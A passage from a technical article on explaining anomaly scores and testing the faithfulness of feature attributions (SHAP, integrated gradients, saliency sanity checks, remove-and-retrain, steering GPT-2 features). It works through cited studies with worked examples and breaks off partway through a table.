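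Their main experiment was unlikely to reveal this problem because it altered one feature of a normal row by adding or subtracting between 1 and 2 standard deviations, which seldom leaves the feature at its average. They repeated this 100 times per dataset and scored each method by the average of 1 divided by the altered feature's rank. The table shows the results for the detector closest to an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder that uses reconstruction error as its anomaly score.

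| Dataset (features) | Errors of single features | Kernel SHAP, 8 cluster centres | Kernel SHAP, 8 nearest rows | Integrated gradients | Minimised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid (6) | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Breast cancer (9) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Network attacks (10) | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Lymphography (59) | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
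| Musk molecules (166) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Heart rhythm (274) | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

*1 means that the altered feature always ranked first.*

Kernel SHAP with fixed cluster centres did badly on most datasets. This matters in practice because the method resembles what users get when they pass a summarised background set to the SHAP library. Minimising the score worked far better, but on average no better than using the errors directly, which needs no extra computation. Takeishi and Kawahara suggest that the errors did well because the added noise was independent of the rest of the row.

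The case for minimising is stronger for other detectors. With a Gaussian mixture model, which scores a row by how improbable it is, minimising reached 0.95 on the musk data, while scoring each feature separately reached only 0.06. On the network data, scoring separately did better, reaching 0.87 against 0.56 for minimising. The revised paper, *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2023), concludes only that the methods are potentially useful, which fits these mixed results.

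### References on fraud records and photographs

Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023) make a larger comparison of references in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, using two datasets. The first contains financial records from a simulated production company. They trained an autoencoder on 32,337 normal records and explained 86 fraudulent ones, in which auditing experts had marked the suspicious features. The second, MVTec, contains photographs of industrial products with the defects outlined. They used the wire mesh photographs, 57 of them faulty, and a detector that compares two image networks instead of reconstructing the picture.

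The ROC score is the percentage chance that a method ranks a truly anomalous feature above a normal one, so random rankings should score about 50.

| Method | Reference | Fraud records | Wire mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Average of the training data | 74.4 | 64.5 |
| SHAP | Zeros | 82.1 | 67.8 |
| SHAP | Nearest normal row | 56.0 | 66.8 |
| SHAP | Minimised score | 88.6 | 57.7 |
| Integrated gradients | Average of the training data | 78.8 | 64.1 |
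| Integrated gradients | Zeros | 84.4 | 67.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Nearest normal row | 54.9 | 70.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Minimised score | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| Size of the gradient | None | 50.4 | 72.4 |
| Gradient times input | None | 88.1 | 76.5 |

On the fraud records, changing only the reference moved SHAP's result by more than 30 points. The nearest normal row worked well as a reference in the tank but ranked last here. The tank data has a normal row for every temperature, but the nearest of 32,337 business records may differ from a fraudulent one in many harmless ways, and SHAP can assign part of the anomaly score to each difference.

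Gradient times input came within a point of the best SHAP result with only one backward pass. It always gives 0 to a feature whose value is 0, so its success implies that few of the suspicious entries were zeros. It would fail on data where faults look like the stuck thermometer. For most of these methods, scores varied by 11 to 17 points between individual frauds, so a gap of one point means little. Uniform random numbers scored 22.7 on the fraud records instead of about 50, so these figures are safer for comparing methods than for judging how far a method is above chance.

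SHAP performed poorly on the wire mesh with every reference. An average image is a grey blur, so pasting part of it over a bent wire creates a blurred patch, which is itself an anomaly. Pasting in part of the most similar normal photograph leaves wires that do not meet at the edges of the patch. In both cases the anomaly score can stay high after the fault is gone, leaving SHAP without the drop in score it needs to identify the fault.

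Minimising the score should solve this, and it raised the result for integrated gradients to 96.2. But Tritscher and colleagues could not tell the optimised photographs from the originals, and the wires were still bent. The program had created adversarial examples, making tiny pixel changes that caused the detector to classify a faulty mesh as normal. Most of the changes were near the defects, which helps to explain the high result. However, the reference still shows a faulty mesh, so an explanation based on it shows which pixels to change to get a normal classification, and these are not necessarily the pixels that show the fault.

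They recommend searching only among plausible inputs, as some counterfactual explanation methods do. The University of Würzburg's *Our Paper "Generative Inpainting for Shapley-Value-Based Anomaly Explanation" was accepted at xAI* announces a later project from the same group, which uses diffusion models, which generate realistic data, to adapt these explanations to anomaly detection.

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs no reference, but the version they tested scored only 65.3 on the fraud records. That version treats the input as a constant when comparing it with the reconstruction. Letting the calculation flow through the input as well raised the result to 88.0, but the attributions no longer add up to the anomaly score.

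### Two sensors that disagree

Even with the exact distribution of normal data, Shapley values can implicate a healthy sensor. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, use the improbability of the readings as the value function:

v(S) = −ln p(x_S)

where p is the probability density of the readings in S under normal conditions. They then declare a sensor faulty if its Shapley value exceeds a threshold, chosen to make as few errors as possible.

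If the sensors are independent, their joint density is the product of the separate densities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Adding sensor i to any coalition therefore raises v by the same amount, −ln p(x_i). An average of equal numbers is that number, so

φ_i = −ln p(x_i)

The Shapley value and the single term v({i}) give exactly the same test, so for 20 sensors, all but one of the full formula's 524,288 terms per sensor are unnecessary.

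Detectors based on reconstruction rely on sensors that are not independent. With two sensors, the Shapley value of the first is

φ_1 = ½ · [−ln p(x1) − ln p(x1 | x2)]

The first term depends only on sensor 1. The second measures how surprising its reading is given the reading of sensor 2. Suppose both readings normally have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation ρ. Apart from a constant, the second term is

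−ln p(x1 | x2) = (x1 − ρ·x2)² / [2·(1 − ρ²)]

If a fault adds A to sensor 2, the expected value of sensor 1 shifts by ρA while its actual reading stays normal. On average, φ_1 rises by

ρ²A² / [4·(1 − ρ²)]

For a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.44·A². A fault of five standard deviations in sensor 2 therefore adds about 11 to the Shapley value of sensor 1. The variable part of that value averages 0.5 on normal data, so a large enough fault in sensor 2 will push sensor 1 past any fixed threshold. In simulations with this correlation, Blum and colleagues found that the probability of declaring the healthy sensor faulty approached 1 as the fault grew. The false-alarm rate of the single term v({1}) stayed constant because that term does not depend on sensor 2.

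This failure affects the threshold but not the ranking. The same fault adds 0.94·A² to the value of sensor 2, the faulty sensor, so a chart would still show it first. The healthy sensor's value rises ρ²/(2 − ρ²) times as much, which is 47% at a correlation of 0.8 and 96% at 0.99, so the bars for two closely matched sensors would be almost equal.

The single term suits faults that push a reading outside its normal range, but it can miss faults that break the agreement between readings, because it ignores the relation between sensors. In the row (0, 3, 3), sensor 1 is stuck at 0, its most ordinary value, so v({1}) is as low as possible and the test would not flag the sensor. An explanation of such a fault has to use the other sensors, and may then attribute part of the anomaly to them.

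### When the detector is wrong

In the row (0, 3, 3), the detector was right to raise an alarm, and only the explanation was wrong. The detector can also miss an error, because the tank's anomaly score is 0 whenever all three readings are wrong by the same amount, however large. There is then no alarm to explain, and any attribution of the score would add up to 0.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that this is a general property of linear autoencoders. A linear autoencoder projects each row onto a flat surface fitted to the normal data. A row on the surface comes back unchanged, so its error is 0. Since the surface has no edge, a row can be arbitrarily far from all normal data and still have an error of 0.

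Nonlinear networks can behave in the same way. Beyond the training data, a network of max(0, s) units may stop switching units on and off, which makes it linear there. Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on artificial data and found areas of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the data. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, reduced the problem but produced a band of low error between two clusters of normal data.

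They also trained a convolutional autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, with a middle layer of two numbers. They decoded a point far from those of the training digits to generate an image that resembles none of the three. The autoencoder reconstructed this image with an error of 0.014, while its lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Another network, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a mixture of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for real digits.

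These images show that blind spots exist, but the researchers searched for them deliberately, so this doesn't establish how often real anomalies fall into them. In one case, the low-error region near the 1s contained an unusually slanted 1, which the detector should accept. The blind spots depended on the digits and the random seed, and some vanished after one round of training and returned after the next. A detector that does well on known anomalies may therefore still have blind spots.

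Blind spots also affect explanations. When a program replaces missing features by minimising the anomaly score, it may choose values that fall in a blind spot, as it probably did with the bent wires. The same autoencoder can therefore miss some anomalies and supply bad references for explaining others.

### Time series and sound

Machines usually produce a stream of readings, and the detector examines a short window at a time. A 10-second window with 69 features per second gives SHAP 690 inputs to explain, and a technician who wants to know which device to inspect has to add up the SHAP values for each device. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) groups the inputs before computing Shapley values, so a sensor's readings over the whole window are either all present or all missing. Other groupings treat each second, or each stage of the industrial process, as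 one feature.

Researchers tested ShaTS on SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant subjected to controlled attacks. The detector flagged 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. ShaTS ranked an attacked device first in 14 of these, compared with 6 for Kernel SHAP with the values added up afterwards. ShaTS ranked the attacked stage of the process first in 19 attacks and Kernel SHAP in 8. During one attack on a chemical sensor, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the total and Kernel SHAP gave it 17.8%.

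Grouping probably explains only part of the difference. Kernel SHAP used 3,428 coalitions to estimate 690 values, about five per value, while ShaTS used up to 880 for each of its 44 sensor values. Some of Kernel SHAP's mistakes may therefore be sampling error, which more coalitions would reduce. The detector was a classifier trained on labelled attacks, so the results may not carry over to autoencoders.

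No estimator can attribute an anomaly to a feature that is not one of the model's inputs. In one of the attacks, the attackers manipulated a valve that was not among the inputs, so neither method could identify it. ShaTS still ranked the right stage of the process first, with 31.6% of the total, because the valve affected devices that were among the inputs.

*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* found that a masked autoencoder gave better explanations of anomalies in sound than an ordinary one. The recordings came from a wood planer, which smooths boards, and the anomalies were broken, stuck or uneven boards. The program turned each ten-second recording into a picture of pitch over time and hid 30% of the picture from the masked autoencoder during training.

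This kind of training may work because it discourages copying. An ordinary autoencoder can copy part of an anomaly to its output, which lowers the error exactly where the anomaly is. A network that has to fill gaps learns to predict each part from its surroundings, much like predicting one thermometer from the other two. Detection became slightly worse, but the difference was small given how much the runs varied. Over five training runs, the probability of ranking an anomalous recording above a normal one averaged 0.864, compared with 0.885 for the ordinary autoencoder.

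The study's test of faithfulness replaces the highlighted parts with their reconstruction and computes

max(1 − new error / old error, 0)

This avoids the unrealistic values that averages can introduce, but a replacement that makes the recording look more anomalous scores 0, the same as one that has no effect. One version of the test replaces only segments that overlap with the experts' markings, so highlighting the wrong parts as well doesn't lower an explanation's score. The experts marked 46 recordings and left out those with unclear sounds, so the results provide little evidence about faint anomalies.

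### Before acting on an alarm

Some of these errors are easy to catch with a few extra runs of the autoencoder.

1. Put each reading next to its reconstruction, its long-run average and its usual error. If a feature has a large error but an attribution near 0, check whether its value equals the reference. For the stuck thermometer, the numbers would be a reading of 0, a reconstruction of 2 and an average of 0.

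2. Repeat the explanation with normal rows recorded under similar conditions, such as other days when the water was warm. If the leading feature changes, report both results and treat neither as a diagnosis.

3. Replace the suspected reading with the value that the other readings imply, and run the detector again. Then do the same for the next candidates. Setting sensor 1 to 3 lowers the score from 6 to 0, while setting sensor 2 to 1.5, the mean of the other two, lowers it only to 4.5. Look at the repaired row as well, since a low score is no evidence of a repair if the row still contains the fault.

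4. Test the whole procedure on planted faults. Take normal rows, alter one feature at a time and count how often the explanation ranks it first. Include features frozen at their average as well as sudden jumps, because a method can find one kind of fault and miss the other.

5. Look for blind spots in the detector. With a middle layer of two numbers, one can decode a grid of points and inspect any that have a low error but lie far from the training data. For larger layers, Bouman and Heskes suggest an optimisation that searches for such points.

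The last step is to inspect the equipment. Suppose the water is 3 degrees too warm and two thermometers are stuck, so the readings are (0, 0, 3). The squared errors are 1, 1 and 4, SHAP with the average row gives (0, 0, 6), and minimising the score gives (1.25, 1.25, 3.5). All three methods assign the largest value to the only working sensor, and setting its reading to 0 would reduce the anomaly score to 0. Takeishi and Kawahara point out that locating a fault rigorously requires a physical or causal model of the system. In this example, a technician could quickly check which sensors work by measuring the water with a hand-held thermometer.

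## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it matches what a person expects to see. A saliency map that outlines the bird in a photograph is plausible, but an edge detector draws a very similar outline without using a classifier. Plausibility is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, and analysts need tests that involve the model. The test that needs the least computation erases what the model has learned and checks whether the attribution changes.

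### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and recomputes the map after each step. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

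The tests covered an ImageNet classifier and small networks for handwritten digits and clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps hardly changed even when every layer had random weights. The two-input network is an extreme case, because guided backpropagation gives (0, 0) there whatever weights savings and income have. If those weights become 0.5 and 0.25, the gradient at (0.2, 0.2) changes from (1, 2) to (0.5, 0.25).

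With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the object remained visible, but the signs of the attributions changed. Both methods multiply by the input, so with a black reference they assign 0 to the black background of a digit whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that the ranking of pixels stayed similar to the original if they ignored the signs, but if they kept them, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers.

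Whether these two methods pass thus depends on what one compares. Sarpong and Commey list both as passing, while *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing. An analyst should compare both the signed numbers and the pictures. Sarpong and Commey list no randomisation results for Kernel SHAP or LIME, so anyone relying on either method should run the test on their own model.

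A pass shows only that the attribution depends on the weights or the labels. Random noise, drawn afresh for each network, would pass too.

### Why a failed test can mislead

The maps of a trained and an untrained network should sometimes look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, while a trained one responds to it because the digit determines the label. Similar maps are then weak evidence about the method.

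They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps looked different from the map for a random network. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object.

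These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model, but they don't show that its maps are reliable for ordinary photographs. The evidence consists mainly of example images. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

The three thermometers show the same effect. Suppose an untrained autoencoder returns 0 for every sensor. For the readings (0, 3, 3), its anomaly score is 18, and SHAP with the average row as the reference gives (0, 9, 9). The trained autoencoder's SHAP values are (0, 3, 3), so the two charts have the same shape, although both sets of values are correct for their detectors. For the readings (3, 3, 3), the SHAP values are (0, 0, 0) for the trained detector and (9, 9, 9) for the untrained one, so it is worth testing several inputs, including some that only a trained model would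 handle correctly.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. The first concerns how the test measures similarity. A common choice is the structural similarity index, which compares small patches of two maps, A and B. One of its factors is

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For two patches of independent noise, σ_AB averages 0, so this factor is close to 0 and the maps count as very different. A noisy method therefore gets an excellent score, and gradients of deep networks are noisy.

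The second objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no change to the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map will leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to stay influential. If ten activations are at least ten times as large as ten others, and random weights give the large ones a positive total, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the small ones outweigh them at most about 3% of the time. Randomising a single layer of ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry signals past each group of layers, left the 1,000 class scores clearly correlated with the original ones.

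This second argument doesn't fully justify guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed even after Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer. But it does mean that a method isn't necessarily worse because its map changes less. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Several of them helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which also scores poorly in such rankings, but their involvement doesn't affect whether the argument about noise is sound.

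Whether an explanation passes these tests depends on the model as well as the method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to object detectors and reported that explanations of one of them, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

### Removing the top-ranked features

A method that passes the randomisation test may still rank the wrong features first. To check the ranking, the analyst removes features from the input, starting with the largest attribution, and records the output after each step. The resulting deletion curve should fall quickly if the ranking is right. For an insertion curve, the analyst starts from a blurred or empty input and adds the features back in the same order, and the curve should rise quickly. The analyst should also compute both curves with the features in random order for comparison, since removing or adding any features usually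 changes the output somewhat.

Binder and colleagues used a version of this test on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images, replacing the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test, clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

The deletion test has trouble with redundant features. For the loan applicant at (1, 1), removing either savings or income alone leaves the score at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. Every ranking therefore produces the same deletion curve, so the curve can't show which ranking is better.

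A related measure, infidelity, uses the size of each attribution as well as its rank. Sarpong and Commey give the definition:

infidelity = E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here I is the vector of amounts the analyst subtracts from the inputs, φ is the attribution, and I·φ is the drop in output that the attribution predicts. The average is over many choices of I. A low value means the predicted drops are close to the actual ones.

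Suppose the analyst changes the savings, the income or both for the applicant at (1, 1), each a third of the time. The result depends on how large the changes are.

| Attribution at (1, 1) | Infidelity, features set to 0 | Infidelity, features lowered by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, (1/3, 2/3) | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| SHAP, (1/2, 1/2) | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| Best fit to large changes, (1/3, 1/3) | 0.11 | 0.002 |

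The gradient is the worst of the four for large changes and perfect for small ones. The best possible attribution for large changes adds up to only 2/3, so it violates completeness. A good infidelity score shows that an attribution predicts the effect of the chosen kind of change, which is useful if the user cares about that kind.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Removing part of an input can also lower the model's output because the damaged input is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information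 was still there, but the original network could not use it because it had not been trained on such images.

The remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) computes an attribution for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the attribution method found the informative pixels, accuracy should drop more than it does when random pixels are removed.

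The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered versions of three photograph collections and trained five networks for each setting. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing random pixels, at every removal fraction tested. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. Two SmoothGrad variants did far better than random removal. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

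A small dataset shows more clearly what retraining measures. It has 16 features, of which only the first four carry information about the label:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label is whether a variable z is positive, and only the first four of the 16 features depend on z. All 16 share one source of noise, and each also has its own. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. When they removed these features without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12.

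They regard the fall without retraining as an error of the older test, but it occurs because the original model used those 12 features. The features contain the shared noise η, so a least-squares model can use them to estimate the noise and subtract it from the four informative features. Removing them makes that model less accurate, even though a new model can predict the label without them. Retraining tests whether the remaining features contain enough information to predict the label. Removal without retraining is an imperfect test of what the existing model relies on.

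The same difference appears whenever two columns duplicate each other. If a lender's model uses only the first copy, removing it and retraining doesn't reduce accuracy, because the new model uses the second. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend removing features in several stages, so that accuracy drops sharply once the last copy is gone. They also note that the retrained network is not the one that produced the attributions.

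### Blurred maps score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another problem with the retraining test, which is that blurring a finished attribution map can improve its score. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. If the test measured how much a map reveals about the network, the blurred map should not score higher.

In one counterexample, the input is two random bits and the label is the first bit. An attribution method marks whichever bit the model treats as important, which is the first in half of the cases and the second in the other half. Removing the marked bit therefore leaves the label readable half of the time. Replacing every attribution with one that marks the first bit always removes the label and gives a perfect retraining score, even though the new attributions contain no information about the model.

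The 2026 version of the paper reports the same effect on photographs. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a later version of the test designed to reduce its biases. This is probably because of the shape of the removed region. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained network still reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, because neighbouring pixels supply much of the missing information. Its accuracy was 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed.

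An earlier experiment is consistent with this. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that, on small photographs, removing pixels selected using Deep SHAP, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, smooth maps, did much better. The paper's own method scored close to Grad-CAM after its maps were smoothed.

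Blurriness may also partly explain why the two SmoothGrad variants did well, since they tended to remove whole objects where other methods removed scattered pixels. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's total variation (how much neighbouring pixels differ) alongside its retraining score. In their data, total variation alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy between methods. Comparing each map with a random one of the same smoothness would be a more direct control. The problem is smaller for loan data, where a removed value can't be filled in from neighbouring columns as a pixel can from neighbouring pixels, but a feature's importance can still be hidden if another column contains the same information.

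### Planting a known answer

Removal tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows which features the model uses. An analyst can avoid this problem by testing the attribution method on a model whose relevant features are known, and the simplest way to get one is to write it by hand. If a function returns x1 and ignores x2, an attribution meant to describe the model should give x2 no credit. Conditional SHAP fails this test when the two inputs are correlated, because it credits x2 anyway.

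With a trained network, the analyst has to create a known answer by planting a feature in the data. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. Bastings and colleagues insert an artificial word that reveals the label, train the classifier, verify that it uses the word, and check whether the attribution method ranks the word near the top. A lender could do the same with a meaningless branch code that matches the outcome in most training rows. The lender would verify that the model uses the code by shuffling that column in the test data and checking whether accuracy falls.

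The verification step is essential because the network may not have learned to use the feature planted in the data. In the 16-feature dataset, for example, the "uninformative" features were useful to the model. Yona and Greenfeld's tasks are more convincing where accuracy is 99%, because the network could hardly reach that without using the right object. In the espresso task, accuracy was only about 77%, so some predictions may have relied on the wrong photograph.

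If an attribution method finds a planted signal, as Antwarg and colleagues' method did with planted anomalies, this shows only that the method can find that kind of signal in that kind of model. An obvious artificial word is probably easier to find than a subtle combination of ordinary words, so the planted signal should resemble the fault the analyst is looking for.

### Changes that should not matter

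A stability test checks whether the attribution stays similar after a small change to the input. One measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution over all inputs within a distance r of the original.

The gradient of the loan score jumps where the score reaches its cap. At (0.33, 0.33) the score is 0.99 and the gradient is (1, 2). At (0.34, 0.34) the score is 1 and the gradient is (0, 0). Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) hardly change between these points, going from (0.33, 0.66) to about (0.333, 0.667). The jump in the gradient is faithful because the slope of the score changes there. A failed stability test therefore does not prove that an attribution is wrong, but the chart for one applicant may not apply to another who is almost identical.

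Deep networks have very many such points. Sarpong and Commey report that Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. constructed tiny changes to images that substantially alter the saliency map but almost preserve the prediction. Adding random noise is a much milder test because it shows how the map typically varies and can miss these specially chosen changes.

In *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, Galinkin (2022) notes that methods that work by altering the input, such as LIME, have been less consistent in experiments than gradient methods when the input changes slightly. Some of this variation may come from random sampling, so the analyst should first repeat the explanation on the unchanged input with different seeds. Galinkin also warns that developers can build models whose attributions hide what the models rely on.

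An attribution method can easily be stable without being faithful to the model. A method that returns the same attribution for every input is perfectly stable, and smoothing makes almost any map more stable.

Kindermans and colleagues proposed a different check, in which the analyst adds a constant to the inputs and adjusts the network to compensate. Every prediction stays the same, so the explanation arguably should too. Suppose the lender records savings as x1 + 1 and changes the network to match:

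f(x) = 1 − max(0, 2 − x1 − 2·x2)

The applicant who was at (0.2, 0.2) is now at (1.2, 0.2) and still scores 0.6. The gradient is still (1, 2), but gradient times input changes from (0.2, 0.4) to (1.2, 0.4). SHAP and integrated gradients with (0, 0) as the reference also give (1.2, 0.4), because a savings input of 0 now stands for −1 on the original scale. Moving the reference to (1, 0) restores (0.2, 0.4). For these two methods, the check mainly detects a reference that no longer represents the same input as before.

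Another harmless change affects even the plain gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out that adding the same function of the input, g(x), to every raw class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes each score's gradient. If two classes have the scores x1 and x2, the first score's gradient with respect to (x1, x2, x3) is (1, 0, 0). Adding 10·x3 to both scores changes it to (1, 0, 10), although x3 affects neither probability. Ordinary training adjusts the network according to its probabilities, so the training objective doesn't directly constrain g. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore argue that a clear-looking gradient map may reflect something other than what separates the classes.

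The component g, which the gradients of both class scores share, cancels out in the gradient of the difference between the scores. If a bright region of a saliency map disappears when the map is computed from this difference, the region raised or lowered both scores equally and does not explain why the network preferred one class.

### Changing features inside a language model

Besides changing the inputs or the weights, an analyst can change a quantity inside the network and compare the effect with the attribution. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*.

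They used a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce the activations in one layer of the language model. Unlike the autoencoders used for anomaly detection, it has a very wide middle layer, with 32,768 units in this case, and training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given input. Each unit is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

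Xie and Al-Moubayed gave the language model sentences from film reviews and trained a logistic regression, called a probe, to predict from the features whether each sentence was positive. The probe was right 76% of the time. They then selected the 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the probe and were active in at least 5% of the sentences.

To measure a feature's effect, they increased it slightly at the last word of a sentence, a technique called steering. They then let the language model continue from there and recorded the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They computed two rank correlations between attributions and effects, one called importance, which compares their sizes, and one called direction, which compares their signed values. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

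| What the method explains | Method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear probe | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small neural probe | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small neural probe | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Small neural probe | Gradient times (input minus average) | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP gave a modest indication of which features mattered but no useful indication of the direction of their effects. The linear probe's weights, which require no explanation method, did much better on direction. On the neural probe, the three attribution methods agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods cannot replace measuring effects.

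That conclusion is sound, but the figures do not show that SHAP explained the probe badly. SHAP values are exact for a linear probe, but the test compares them with the language model, which may use the features differently from the probe.

The direction result for the linear probe also has a simpler explanation. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP value over 2,000 sentences, which gives

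average SHAP value = weight · (average in the 2,000 sentences − average in the background)

The background was 100 sentences from the same collection, so the two averages differ mainly by sampling error and the sign of the result is close to random. The direction correlation would likely be near zero even if every weight had the right sign. This problem comes from averaging signed SHAP values and does not affect explanations of single sentences.

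They also tested individual sentences, switching features off rather than increasing them. Among the features active in a sentence, the direction correlation was 0.144 for that sentence's own SHAP values and −0.311 for the average SHAP values. The sentence's own values did better, but their correlation was still weak.

The study also includes a planted-truth test. When the researchers added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, 79% of the time SHAP ranked a feature whose activation had changed above one whose activation had not. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They suggest this is because a deletion changes many features slightly. Analysts should therefore be careful about using SHAP to explain why something is missing from a text.

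These results come from one small model, one layer and one task. In repeated tests on random samples of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests, although samples of this size can easily miss a moderate correlation.

### A reporting checklist

No single test shows that an attribution is faithful, and different tests can favour different methods. Sarpong and Commey propose ten items to report with any attribution, including at least one randomisation result, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. The table shows a condensed version of their list, filled in for exact SHAP on the loan applicant at (1, 1).

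| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Two-input network, loan score, one applicant |
| Features and display | Savings and income, ungrouped, signed values |
| Reference and missing features | (0, 0), score 0; missing features take these values |
| Method and budget | Exact SHAP, all four coalitions, no sampling error |
| Guarantees | Values add up to 1; they do not give the effect of a small change |
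| Randomisation | New weights of 0.5 and 0.25 change the values from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.25) |
| Faithfulness | Infidelity 0.17 with features set to 0 |
| Stability | Lowering either input by up to 0.1 changes each value by at most 0.05 |
| Known weakness | The chart hides that either feature alone would give the full score |

Two more recommendations follow from the other 2026 work. A study that uses retraining should report how smooth its maps are, as Song and colleagues advise. A study that intervenes on features should report size and direction separately, because a method can do reasonably well on one and fail on the other.

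## What a user may conclude from an attribution

Users can easily read too much into even a correct attribution. According to Sarpong and Commey, marginal SHAP describes what would happen to the prediction if someone forced a feature to its reference value. But a SHAP value is an average over feature orders, so the chart alone doesn't show what a particular change would do. For the loan applicant at (1, 1), income's SHAP value is 1/2, yet the score stays at 1 when income drops to 0.

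### Equal attributions and opposite responses

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit of this kind. The theorem covers every complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

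Suppose a lender's score is a function of savings plus a function h of income. The applicant's income is 0.5 and the reference income is 0. By linearity, the attribution of income depends only on h, and by completeness it equals h(0.5) − h(0). The values of h at other incomes don't affect the attribution.

| Income function h | h(0) | h(0.5) | Attribution of income | h(0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
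| Rises steadily | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
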